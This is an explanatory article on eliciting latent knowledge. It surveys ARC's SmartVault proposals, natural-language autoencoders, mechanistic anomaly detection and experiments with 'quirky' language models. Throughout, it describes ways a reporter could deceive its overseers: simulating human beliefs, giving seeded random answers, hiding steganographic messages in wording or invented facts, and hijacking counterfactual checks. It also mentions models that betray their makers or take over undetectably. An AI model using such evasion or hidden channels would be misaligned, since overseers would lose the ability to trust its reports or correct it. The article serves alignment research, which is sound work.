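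A reporter could also cheat more simply by simulating people on questions they can settle and answering the rest from any simple, consistent picture of the world that fits those answers. Making up such a picture takes some computation, so the penalty still helps the translator a little. Christiano and colleagues considered their own argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight" and thought some check might give translation a large advantage.

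Consistency training for language models often has the narrower aim of getting a model to give the same answer when the wording or context changes. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses a method of this kind on 100 facts that the model first got wrong, to test whether newly learned knowledge holds up when the context changes. This is useful when the developer knows the right answer, but it would not expose a human simulator, because a person's opinion about the diamond stays the same when the question is reworded. Such training could also make a wrong answer more stable. The title of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) expresses a related concern.

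### Requiring continuous answers

Sam Marks won a prize in the ELK contest for proposing that a reporter's answers should change only a little when the world changes only a little. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond in place. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. On the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up entirely between two frames.

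The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, and the direct translator answers "No, the diamond is gone" to both. The human simulator answers that the diamond is gone for attempts one to nine, because the screen is visible on its way up, but answers "Yes" for the tenth. A tiny change in the screen's speed reverses the simulator's answer. The footage can vary continuously with the state of the room while the inference from the footage back to the room changes abruptly.

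A developer could find pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in the predictor and penalize the reporter if its answers to them differ greatly. The penalty would apply mainly to quantities that people expect to vary smoothly, such as the positions and orientations of objects.

Favoring reporters whose answers change smoothly with the predictor's activations assumes that nearby activations represent similar worlds. A predictor that describes the world in sentences breaks this assumption, because "the diamond is in the room" and "the diamond is not in the room" differ by one word. A truthful reporter then has to change its answer completely after a tiny change in the activations. A human simulator could easily give smoother answers.

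The developer could train the predictor to learn a smoother representation, such as one where the footage or the next moment varies continuously with the internal state. Nobody knows whether such a representation always exists. Small differences in the world can also quickly lead to very different outcomes. For example, a slight difference in momentum decides whether a ball rolling toward the top of a ridge goes over or rolls back. The center had not found a definition of continuity under which the translator is always smoother than the simulator.

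Linear readers for single concepts in language models do better on this requirement, because the sum they compute changes smoothly with the activations, and the answer changes to "Yes" only when that sum crosses a threshold. The penalty might therefore be reasonable for concepts that a network stores as directions, but a linear reader that tracks what people believe would be just as smooth.

### Changing the predictor's mind

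Abram Demski's prize-winning proposal uses the reporter to change the predictor's state and then checks whether the consequences make sense. It works in five steps:

1. The developer runs the predictor on an input, and a person questions the reporter about it.
2. The person, or a random choice, supplies a hypothetical, such as "What if the diamond had been in the robber's bag?"
3. The developer makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that causes the reporter to give this answer.
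4. The predictor recomputes everything downstream of the change.
5. The reporter answers other questions about the new state, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible.

With a direct translator, the change should move the diamond in the predictor's model of the room. The recomputed forecast then shows an empty pedestal, and the other answers agree with it. With a human simulator, the smallest change might alter only a few frames of the forecast footage. Since the predictor calculates the footage last, the change would affect nothing else, and later frames might still show the diamond.

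This is easiest when each answer depends on a fixed set of variables, because the developer then knows what to change. A predictor that keeps a list of claims in no fixed order has no such set. The developer would have to search across all the activations for the change that alters the fewest activations.

A bad reporter can exploit that search. The center describes one that monitors a fixed part of the computation, the "signal". While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If something has altered the signal, the reporter decodes the alteration into a hypothetical and simulates a person who looks at the footage and answers questions as if the hypothetical were true.

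Suppose that moving the diamond properly would mean changing 5,000 activations, while the signal consists of 30 activations that can each be on or off. The signal can then encode about a billion hypotheticals. The search for the smallest change will always choose the signal, since it never has to alter more than 30 activations. The reporter's other answers will also be plausible, because they come from a simulated person reasoning about that hypothetical. The developer would conclude that the reporter and predictor agree about cause and effect, although the predictor's representation of the diamond never changed.

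### Rewarding varied answers

The human simulator gives the same answers for a safe diamond and a perfectly hidden swap, while the translator's answers differ. Some contestants therefore proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers are hard to predict, or if they change when the predictor's state changes.

A human simulator can vary its answers by using the predictor's state as a *random seed*, a source of arbitrary numbers. If a person would give a hidden swap a one-in-a-thousand chance, the simulator could turn some digits of the predictor's activations into a number from 1 to 1,000 and report a swap whenever the number is 1. It could choose its answers about the robber's route and the contents of his bag the same way, using the probabilities a person would assign.

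Two rooms with the same footage now get different answers because their activations differ, but the differences in the answers are unrelated to what happened in the rooms. People are confident on the training questions, so the reporter still matches nearly every label. Using the activations this way adds little length or running time, so if the original simulator was much simpler and faster than the translator, the random one is too.

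A reward for variety can even give random answers a higher score than true ones. If thieves hide the swap in 10 percent of the unlabeled cases, a truthful answer to "Is the diamond there?" carries 0.47 bits of information on average, while a coin flip carries one bit. Because those cases have no labels, training on labels would not penalize the coin flip there.

### Answers that help a second AI

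Random answers vary, but they should be hard to use. So the most common idea among the contest's winning entries was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI perform a task. Carl Shulman, Mary Phuong, and Victoria Krakovna with Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar proposed versions of this, among others. Usually the second AI guesses the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. In other versions, it forecasts future footage, tampers with sensors, or defends them. It may receive only a few answers, or it may question the reporter without limit.

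The translator's answers ought to help a second AI infer the predictor's state, since "the diamond is in the bag" carries a lot of information about that state. A random-seed reporter's answers also depend on the activations, but in a scrambled way, and an AI with unlimited computation might still recover information about the activations from those answers. The proposal is therefore most plausible when the second AI has too little computation to undo the scrambling.

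#### Messages in the wording

A reporter can also hide a coded message to the second AI in its answers, a practice known as *steganography*. Suppose there are 16 equally natural ways to say that the diamond is on the pedestal. The choice among them can carry four bits, so 1,000 such answers can carry 4,000 bits about the predictor's activations without changing what any answer means to a person. Because the reporter and the second AI train together, they can settle on a simple code.

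A reporter can also pass information through its answers to questions that people cannot settle. If nobody knows what is in the robber's left pocket, the reporter can say "keys" to signal one fact about the activations and "a coin" to signal another. Unless the true answers are already as varied as possible, made-up answers can carry more information than truthful ones. The center considered such channels almost always available, so it gave only honorable mentions to proposals that fail because of them.

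Entrants had two main ways of closing them. They could remove the choice of wording, either by rewriting every answer in a standard form or by asking only questions with a few possible answers. They could also require the answers to agree with one another, so that the reporter could not make up each one independently. An answer about the robber's pocket would then have to fit with everything else the reporter said about the robber.

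#### Messages in the facts

Even then, many complete accounts of the world fit the footage and would seem reasonable to a person, and the reporter can encode a message in its choice among them. For example, if 20 objects are out of view and a person considers eight places equally likely for each, independently of the others, the choice of places carries 60 bits.

The center's extreme example is a reporter that sends messages through claims about the far side of the moon, which nothing else in its answers contradicts. A developer could avoid that by leaving out questions unrelated to the task. The problem is harder to avoid in the situations that matter, because if the camera may be showing a fake picture, the footage leaves much of the room undetermined, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reporter would say that tampering happened whenever the message it was sending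 required it, so a person would learn nothing about the camera from that answer.

This counterexample also assumes that a reporter can find such accounts and encode messages in them without too much computation. When the facts are closely connected, choosing a consistent set that also spells out a message could be very hard. The center considered this a substantial additional pessimistic assumption, which is why these proposals won prizes.

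Using several reporters might make it harder to communicate in code, since an AI trained with one reporter couldn't read another's private code. But reporters that train together, or that all train with the same second AI, may develop a shared code.

### Usefulness to people, or to the predictor

Rewarding the reporter for being useful to people does not work any better. Suppose the reward depends on how well a person can forecast the rest of the footage from the reporter's answers. After a hidden theft, truthful answers would lead the person to expect an empty pedestal, but the camera will keep showing a diamond. The human simulator's answers reflect the coming footage, so they lead the person to the right forecast. The simulator may need a lot of computation, but penalizing computation fails in the case of the robber who tampers first.

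Another proposal makes the reporter useful to the predictor. The predictor works for a while, and the reporter translates the predictor's state into human concepts. A separate AI that reasons with the human's model continues from there, and the reporter translates the result back for the predictor. If the reporter is a human simulator, the other AI can only repeat work the predictor has already done, whereas an honest translation might save the predictor some effort.

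The counterexample is a predictor that uses the other AI as a calculator. To get the result of a computation, the reporter could describe a room with a computer in the corner running it, and add that whatever happens next depends on the output. The other AI would then work on the computation. This could be close to the best possible use of the other AI, but the description would have almost nothing to do with the real room.

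### Autoencoders that describe activations in words

Researchers have recently built something close to a reporter that trains by helping a second AI. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from the AI company Anthropic that uses two language models. The *verbalizer* receives an activation from the model under study and describes it in English. The *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and the reconstructor learns at the same time.

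*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the reward as a formula. Let *z* be the original activation and *ẑ* the rebuilt one, both rescaled to the same length:

reward = −MSE(*z*, *ẑ*) = −2(1 − cos(*z*, *ẑ*))

MSE is the mean squared difference between the two lists of numbers, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. A perfect reconstruction gets a reward of 0, one with a cosine of 0.9 gets −0.2, and one at right angles to the original gets −2. The formula does not measure whether the description is true.

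Unlike ARC's reporter, these models have no labeled questions to answer. But they face the same problem of hidden messages, since any wording that helps the reconstructor earns a reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) mentions a safeguard against descriptions that the reconstructor can use but a person cannot understand. A readable description could still contain a hidden message in its word choice or in details nobody can check.

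Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an online post, reports less encouraging results. In autoencoders that started out with plausible descriptions, training on reconstruction lowered the share of plausible descriptions from 21 to 7.6 percent. In autoencoders that started out with implausible ones, such as a claim that a baking recipe is about dogs, it raised the share only from 0.08 to 0.7 percent. The post does not call implausible descriptions false, because they might still reflect something in the model's computation. If the result holds for larger models, the reward does little to keep the descriptions truthful, and much depends on where training starts.

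#### What the descriptions reveal

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether such descriptions bring out latent knowledge. They chose facts about a text that would help a model predict the next word but that it cannot reliably state when asked: the age group of a blog's author, the period when a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They knew the correct answers and asked Qwen3-8B, an open language model, for each fact in 32 phrasings. With almost every phrasing, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

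This shows that reports rewarded for usefulness to another model can contain correct information that the original model does not state, but it does not show that they would expose a hidden theft. The text contained the evidence for these facts, and Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model than Qwen, was far more accurate than Qwen when it read the text. A simulator of a very good reader could therefore have given the same answers.

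Bazzani and Mossing also found that the descriptions can become less useful as the reward rises. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the scores for identifying a book's period and for revealing how the model solved a mathematics problem fell. One possible reason is that the verbalizer replaces information that helps an auditor with information that helps the reconstructor more. The reward also allows degenerate solutions, such as repeating the original text word for word.

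Many descriptions also contained false claims. To reduce them, Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training stage in which another language model rewarded claims it could verify as true and penalized those it could verify as false. The claims became more accurate, but when the two used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. For ELK, this stage has the same limit as ARC's easy questions, because it rewards accuracy only where somebody can check. A verbalizer could learn to be accurate there and make up the rest.

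In another test, Qwen had to look up a fact with a broken tool and sometimes invented the result without disclosing this. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". This test is closer to what ELK requires, because the model's output left out something that its activations may have revealed. But the scores varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of the method.

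### Training many reporters and heeding the alarms

If no single penalty reliably produces a translator, a developer could train many reporters and compare them. Some contestants suggested keeping the reporters that agree with most of the others. The center replied that this can help only if the group contains translators. If training usually produces human simulators, the simulators will agree with one another, and the test will discard any translator.

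Christiano and colleagues instead reject a plan if even one reporter warns of tampering. This makes sense because the reporters make errors in a predictable direction. A reporter that answers the training questions well but fails on hard cases is most likely doing something like human simulation, so it will wrongly say that everything is fine when a person would think so. If one reporter describes tampering that no person would have suspected, it most likely read this from the predictor.

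How much the group helps depends on how its members differ. If each reporter independently had a 10 percent chance of being a translator, a group of 20 would contain at least one 88 percent of the time. But 20 reporters trained the same way will probably all turn out the same. The developer should vary the penalties, the network designs, the training algorithms and the people who supply the labels. Some reporters should learn from a small set of very careful labels, and others from labels on the hardest cases available. Some labels should also come from data that the predictor has never seen, so that it cannot reliably predict what the evaluators can detect.

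Rewarding reporters for differing from the group would produce false alarms. If the others say "The diamond is safe," the easiest way to differ is to say that it isn't, and a random-seed reporter can do so without knowing anything about the diamond. Rewarding reporters for raising alarms has the same effect. Suppose each of 20 reporters independently raises a false alarm on 5 percent of safe plans. If one alarm is enough to reject a plan, the group would reject 64 percent of safe plans, and the developer would soon have to start ignoring warnings. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the group would reject only 2 percent.

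Selecting reporters for disagreement also removes the reason to believe their alarms. An alarm is evidence about the predictor when the reporter had no incentive to raise it, but here training pushed the reporter to disagree, so the alarm is evidence about the training instead.

Christiano and colleagues thought the group approach could make a system significantly safer, because a badly chosen penalty would spoil only some of the reporters. Without it, they would probably have recommended much more caution. They also expected the combined methods to fail for large enough models that learn or plan internally, since such a model may hold knowledge in inner models that none of the reporters has learned to read.

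## Separating the reporters by why their answers come out right

A consistency check examines only a reporter's answers, so a simulator can learn to pass it by giving answers that look consistent. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking instead why the answers are consistent.

People believe, for example, that an object usually falls when someone lets go of it. A reporter's answers across many inputs should be consistent with this belief, and both the direct translator's and the human simulator's answers can be. The direct translator's answers are consistent because something in the predictor makes objects fall in its model of the world, and the translator reports where they are in that model. The human simulator's answers are consistent because it searches for an explanation of the footage, and the human model it uses assigns higher probability to explanations in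 which objects fall.

Christiano and colleagues thought that a bad reporter would find this difference hard to hide. If it invented a clever way of looking consistent, it would often succeed because of its own reasoning about what the training process expects, not because of a fact about the predictor. They admitted that the idea was vague and that they had no good account of what a reason is.

### What counts as a reason

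They tentatively treated a reason as a way to verify that the predictor and reporter together are probably consistent. The crudest reason, which they call "just because", is to run the whole computation on many inputs and check the answers. Often there is a faster way. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11. Suppose the predictor has one neuron for each of these facts, and the later neuron is active with probability σ(8*a* − 4), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *a* is 1 if the earlier neuron is active and 0 if not. The later neuron is then active 98 percent of the time when the earlier one is, and 2 percent of the time when it isn't. These percentages can be calculated from the numbers 8 and −4 without running the predictor.

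The shortcut holds only if no other neuron interferes. A full reason would therefore also have to describe how the other neurons usually behave, and someone would have to verify that description. Christiano and colleagues also considered treating a reason as a chain of small relationships that add up to a large one, or as a pattern of independence between parts of the model.

### Three uses for a reason

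Given a definition, a developer could train pairs, each consisting of a reporter and a reason for its consistency, and use the reasons to choose between pairs. Christiano and colleagues suggested three ways to choose.

The simplest way to separate the reporters is to prefer the one whose consistency has the simpler explanation. The translator's consistency should follow directly from local facts about the predictor. The simulator's takes longer to explain, because those facts must first explain the patterns in the footage, which then explain the answers. But this approach again penalizes complexity, now in the reason instead of the reporter, and it could fail in a similar way. If the predictor tracks atoms, the explanation of why a diamond stays put may be very long. Whatever the predictor is like, the simulator favors stories in which diamonds stay put, and that short fact might explain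 much of its consistency.

A developer could instead prefer reasons that lie in the predictor over those that lie in the reporter. This approach is closest to the original intuition, but Christiano and colleagues did not know how to define the distinction. Any reason will involve both components, since even a simulator's answers depend on the predictor's forecast.

Their third suggestion treats the reason as evidence for a hypothesis, H, that the predictor and the human are reasoning about the same reality and the reporter matches up the right parts of their models:

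odds of H after seeing the reason = odds of H before × P(reason | H) / P(reason | random reporter)

Suppose the prior odds of H are one in a million. A certain kind of reason would turn up half the time if H were true and once in ten billion times for a random reporter. The ratio is 5 billion, so the odds become 5,000 to 1 in favor of H. Now suppose the reporter contains machinery that searches for settings of the human's variables that make the expected relationships hold. It would look consistent whether or not it matched the right parts of the two models. Because the search explains the consistency, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds stay at about one in a million.

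### Asking whether the usual reason applies

Over the following year, the Alignment Research Center moved almost entirely to this approach. Christiano described its new form in November 2022, in the center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a way to check whether a model produced an output for the usual reasons, and it needs no reporter.

The developer starts with situations in which the diamond really stayed in the vault and nobody tampered with the cameras. On these, the predictor forecasts a specific pattern in which millions of pixels form an image of a diamond, several cameras show it consistently from different angles, and it barely changes over time. The developer then looks for an explanation of how the predictor's weights produce this pattern on these inputs. For a predictor that models physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting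 off a stable arrangement of atoms. When a new plan also leads to a forecast of a safe-looking diamond, the developer tests whether the same explanation accounts for the new forecast.

Christiano argues that theft breaks the explanation however the thief hides it:

- If the thief tampers with the camera, the picture no longer comes from light reflected off the diamond.
- If he swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because he built the fake to match, although the atoms on the pedestal have changed.
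- If the fake is perfect down to the last atom, the arrangement is the same as before, but the usual reason for that no longer holds. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them. Here there was a huge disturbance, which somebody had engineered to leave the arrangement unchanged.

He suggests that if a robber did something that left the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we could define that as not stealing it.

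Christiano's kind of anomaly detection examines how the model produces its output, whereas ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs. Let *f* be a measure of the model's output, such as whether the diamond will look safe, and let *x*\* be the new input. The method tries to determine how much of the difference between *f*(*x*\*) and the average of *f* on the training set comes from the mechanisms that normally make *f* vary. It can disagree with outlier detection because a model might handle an ordinary input in a strange way, or a strange input in the ordinary way.

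Because nobody trains a component to answer questions, the training labels cannot produce a human simulator. People still have to judge that the starting set contains little or no tampering, but this is easier than labeling every hard case.

### Explaining a network without sampling it

Nobody can prove that a large network will forecast stable diamonds, so the center looks for *heuristic explanations*. These are arguments that estimate what a computation will do from plausible assumptions, and anyone can revise them when a new argument shows an assumption to be wrong. The most common assumption is that two quantities are independent unless there is a known reason they aren't.

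The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the example of estimating what fraction of the numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. If somebody checks 1,000 random numbers and finds that 520 do, a pollster would estimate 52 percent. A heuristic estimate instead starts from the presumption that each number has a 50 percent chance, independently of the others. The 1,000 results then change only the part of the total that they cover, so the estimate moves from 50 percent to about 50.000002 percent.

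The pollster assumes that the unseen numbers resemble the seen ones. The center wants to avoid this assumption about a neural network, because a network that behaves well on a thousand tests may behave well only on tests. If the estimate is wrong, some structure in the network should explain why, and the estimate has to take that structure into account.

The center's main technique for neural networks is *cumulant propagation*. It starts with statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and calculates the same statistics for each layer in turn, up to the output.

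### Which parts of the explanation cover a new case

A real explanation will have many parts, and some may be bad. Even a carefully chosen training set might contain a little tampering, or the predictor might give tampering some probability. Christiano's procedure allows for this by having the developer pick a small number ε that is larger than the total share of bad reasons in the training set. Any selection of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the safe-looking cases counts as "plausibly good". A new case passes only if every plausibly good selection accounts for it.

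The table shows how this works for an invented training set and an ε of 0.5 percent.

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of safe-looking cases | Can a plausibly good selection omit it? | Result for a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 60% | No | Passes |
| Guards stop the thief | 39.6% | No | Passes |
| A barking dog scares the thief off | 0.3% | Yes | Flagged |
| Hidden tampering | 0.1% | Yes | Flagged |

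The developer doesn't have to know which reason is the bad one. Not knowing causes a false alarm about the dog, but lowering ε to 0.2 percent would remove it. Christiano gives an extreme case in which a billion equally common mechanisms each keep the diamond in view and ε is one in a billion, so any single mechanism could be the bad one. He considers such errors mild and manageable.

The procedure also requires limits on how an explanation can be divided. Selecting reasons has to resemble choosing terms from a sum. If someone could include or omit individual cases at will, they could make the selection fit any case, and the test would be uninformative.

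### When a good plan works for a new reason

The false alarms are more serious when the AI does something useful that never occurred in training. If the training set contains no robberies, the diamond always looks safe because nobody tried to take it. A clever defense against the first thief would be a new reason for the diamond to look safe, and the method could flag it as readily as tampering. A comment under the forum copy of the post argued that in the typical important case, we want an AI to do things for unusual reasons.

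Christiano replied that a system restricted to familiar mechanisms could still find plans no person would understand, as long as the diamond stayed on camera for the usual reason. He added that for some other uses of the method, such as catching a model that only pretends to be cooperative, it may be enough to flag a new situation for people to examine. Most importantly, he thought a second sensor could help separate a defense from tampering.

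Suppose the pedestal has a pressure plate as well as a camera. If the diamond is safe, for whatever reason, that one fact explains both readings. A thief has to tamper with the camera and the plate separately. The developer therefore looks for a selection of reasons that explains each reading individually in the new case, but explains as little as possible of the agreement between them. After a clever defense, any selection that explains the readings must include the fact that the diamond is safe, which is also why the readings agree in the training data. The agreement is therefore explained, and the plan passes. After tampering, a selection can include "the thief tampered with the camera" and "the thief tampered with the plate" but omit the link between them. This leaves the agreement unexplained, so the method flags the plan. Whether this would work depends on details of the explanations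 that nobody had settled, and the center set the question aside.

The center later announced a sequence of posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there, that examines obstacles to its plans. One obstacle is that the boundary between usual and unusual reasons may not separate tampering from legitimate responses. A thief might arrive with an unfamiliar drill, and the system might respond in a way not seen in training. A method strict enough to catch tampering could flag this response too, and if it did so often, people would start ignoring its warnings.

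Another way to separate tampering from honest defense uses the fact that half-finished tampering looks odd. Remove half of the actions from an honest plan, and the thief may get the diamond, but all the cameras will agree that it is gone. Remove half of the actions from a plan that tampers with two cameras, and one may show a diamond while the other shows an empty pedestal. A predictor that forecast such a contradiction for any part of the plan would expose it. This has problems of its own:

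- A plan of 50 actions has about a million billion subsets, so a developer would need an efficient way to search them.
- If the AI hires somebody to do the tampering, removing the hiring removes all of the tampering at once, and no contradiction appears.
- If a thief attacks the cameras and the AI defends each of them, removing half of the defense leaves half of the cameras showing a false picture. The method would then flag an honest plan.

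Deception is a further difficulty. Christiano hopes that a deceptive model's answers vary for different reasons before and after it turns on its makers. In training, they vary with its beliefs about the world, and later with its decisions about how to mislead. But one could also describe the model as choosing whatever serves its goals in both periods. A method tolerant enough to accept new defenses might accept the betrayal as well.

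### Mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

All of this assumes that someone can tell two mechanisms apart by examining the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, also by Christiano, asks whether that is always possible. Its best candidate for a hard case is a test for prime numbers.

The Fermat test picks a random number *a* smaller than *n*, divides *aⁿ* by *n*, and passes *n* if the remainder is *a*. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail quickly. 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every choice of *a* because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor of 561. Numbers like this are called Carmichael numbers.

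People who know only the Fermat test might form the idea of a prime to explain why some numbers pass. If they ask an AI for a large number that passes and also has some property that is rare among primes, it may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans that make the camera show a diamond may return one that tampers with the camera. A predictor that resembled the Fermat test would forecast the right footage whether the diamond was there or the camera had been tampered with, but nothing in it would distinguish the two cases.

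Better tests can tell primes from Carmichael numbers, so this case is not a true example of mechanisms that cannot be distinguished. Christiano did not know of a true example. But people used the Fermat test for a long time before they found the better tests in the 1970s, and he saw no obvious way to derive a better test automatically from the Fermat test. He put about a 20 percent chance on all distinct mechanisms being distinguishable in a sense strong enough to rule out tampering.

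If they are not, the problem extends well beyond anomaly detection. Every penalty in the 2021 report is meant to give honest answers a low loss, which is useless if training cannot produce a reporter that recognizes tampering. Interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, would have the same limit. Christiano resists the argument that such a predictor does not know about the tampering and so has no latent knowledge to elicit. His reasons are that "knowledge" is a vague word and that the AI would still carry out competent plans that took control away from people.

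As an alternative, he considered making sensors so hard to fool that doing the job honestly is easier than fooling them, with other AI systems helping to look for weaknesses. He remained as wary of depending on sensors as he had been in 2021.

### Tests on existing models

Current models may not pose hard cases of ELK, but they produce the same output by different mechanisms, so researchers can test anomaly detection on them now. Christiano considered hidden triggers the cleanest test. An attacker trains a model to behave normally on ordinary inputs and differently on inputs that contain a trigger. The defender, given the model and a set of ordinary inputs, must then recognize a triggered input. The test is hardest if the defender has to commit to a method before the attacker chooses the trigger. Even that version is much easier than deciding whether a model has a trigger without seeing a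 triggered input.

He also proposed small worlds that resemble the SmartVault. In one, a robot can push rocks and a diamond around a grid with two cameras and a pressure plate, and a thief wakes after 200 steps. A model learns to predict the sensor readings, and the task is to distinguish forecasts where the diamond stayed put from those where the robot pushed a rock of the right color in front of a camera. He expected an ordinary classifier trained on labels to solve these easily, since a human simulator would have no advantage there. The challenge is to solve them using only the normal cases.

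*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) brings this task to language models. Several measurements indicate that something good happened, and a detector has to decide whether it did or whether something interfered with the measurements. The developer also has a trusted set of cases without tampering. The task is narrower than judging why an AI acts as it does, because the detector only has to explain the measurements, and the explanation is known in the trusted set. Later work on models trained to give unreliable answers in certain contexts, such as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found detectors that separated reliable from unreliable behavior well on some tasks.

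Success on such tests would show that some mechanisms in current networks are easy to tell apart. The center's method also requires the detector to use an explanation of the model's behavior, and these tests do not check for that. A detector that compares activations with their usual range may catch a trigger simply because the trigger produces unusual values.

### The center's research in 2026

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into three tasks: defining what an explanation is, finding explanations for important behaviors, and checking whether an explanation covers a new instance of a behavior. It identified finding explanations as the main technical risk, and the center has focused its effort on that task.

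Anomaly detection is now an optional part of the agenda. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, the hope makes sense in English, but nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it has mostly been set aside. The center now works on estimating from a network's weights how often it will do something, including things too rare to show up in any test. Its guiding conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that every network design has an estimation method that is, on average over random weights, at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. The center has such a method for randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that the method has to take into account.

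Christiano returned to the center as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely to be true, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. If so, gradient descent could find explanations as it now finds networks. He gives the center about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. In the discussion below the post, he says that the center cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He still believes that explanations will make it possible to train models according to the causes of what people observe, but he has spent little time on this recently.

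### Whether an explanation can be cheap and wrong

A developer can test an explanation even though nobody can check a reporter's answers about a hidden theft. If the explanation implies that the predictor will forecast a safe diamond in 97 percent of cases, the developer can run the predictor and count how often it does. This requires no labels and no knowledge of where the diamond is. An explanation that is merely short will usually fail such a test.

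An explanation can pass the test by accounting for the predictor's behavior and still identify the wrong cause. "The diamond is safe", "the camera receives an image of a diamond" and "people will believe the diamond is safe" are all true together in a clean training set. Christiano concedes that with a single sensor, nothing separates the points along this chain. A developer who took "people will believe the diamond is safe" as the normal reason would end up with the human simulator again. The second sensor narrows the choice by pointing to where the causes of both readings meet, but this depends on a method of dividing up explanations that does not exist yet.

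Interpretability carries a related risk. If a single neuron represents the diamond, a researcher can find it and check its connections to make sure it does not represent what people think about the diamond. But Christiano and colleagues warn that when a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network, researchers can easily read into the network the structure they hope to find. Researchers then have to choose between interpretations by consistency and simplicity, the standards that failed to separate the reporters.

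Scrambling can hide a simulator inside a reporter, and it can also hide structure from anyone trying to explain a finished network. *A Mike's-Eye View* accepts that analyzing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. The center's answer is to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it appears, hoping that the explanation will include whatever the model learns.

Even with a complete explanation of a network, one would still have to choose what to ask of it. Christiano's example is a system that estimates the chance that something would look horribly wrong if he investigated an incident. The estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, because the explanation has to include whatever causes the bad result. It would not rise if the model took over in a way no investigation could reveal. One could ask instead about an investigation held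 at the most damning moment with all AI systems shut down, and Christiano thinks reliable answers to such questions would solve most of the problem. But those answers would still be forecasts of what people would find. To ask about the diamond itself, he says, one has to refer to the causes of the observations, and the center has postponed that work.

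## What experiments on language models have found

Several groups have built tests that could separate a truthful reporter from a human simulator, using current language models in place of the SmartVault's predictor. The conclusions each test can support depend on what it counts as the truth, whose opinion the model might report instead, and how much effort goes into elicitation.

### Right for Alice and wrong for Bob

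In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to sometimes give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. They prepared 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, each with both correct answers and answers that follow a mistaken rule. For addition questions, the rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so 41 + 32 = 83 counts as true and 41 + 32 = 73 as false. For questions about capitals, the rule picks the most populous city in a region, which would make New York City the capital of New York State.

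Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each question set, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly if the name Alice appears in the prompt and follows the mistaken rule if the name Bob appears.

The reporter is a linear probe on a single layer, trained on at most 4,000 labeled questions, so elicitation takes little data and compute. In the main test, the researchers trained the probe on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt. The model's output matches the correct answer there, so the probe could learn to track either one. They then scored it on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt, where the two differ. Bob's answers stand in for the labeler's opinion, although a probe that matched them would be predicting the model's output rather than a person's judgment of the evidence.

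The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a fully reversed ranking scores 0. On Bob's hard questions, the best method scored 0.79. A probe that learned Bob's mistakes scored 0.53 against the truth, and one with correct labels from Alice's prompts scored 0.87. By the researchers' calculation, the best method closed 75 percent of the gap between those two probes, and the other six closed between 54 and 72 percent. When the training and test questions covered every level of difficulty, the best method closed 89 percent.

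Linear probes trained on the correct answers in Bob's prompts scored 0.862, almost the same as in Alice's, so the shortfall on hard questions does not come from missing knowledge. Probes trained on easy questions recovered most of that knowledge.

#### Which layer to read

Early layers gave little signal. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when Bob's name appeared, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to tracking the model's false output. The downstream penalty relies on this order, with the truth available before the expected answer.

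Mallen and colleagues turned this into a rule that picks the earliest layer where the probe's lead over guessing is at least 95 percent of its lead at the best layer. If the best layer scores 0.90 on the easy questions, the rule picks the first layer that scores at least 0.88. A developer could apply the rule without labels for hard cases, but the researchers proposed it after seeing which layers worked for Bob.

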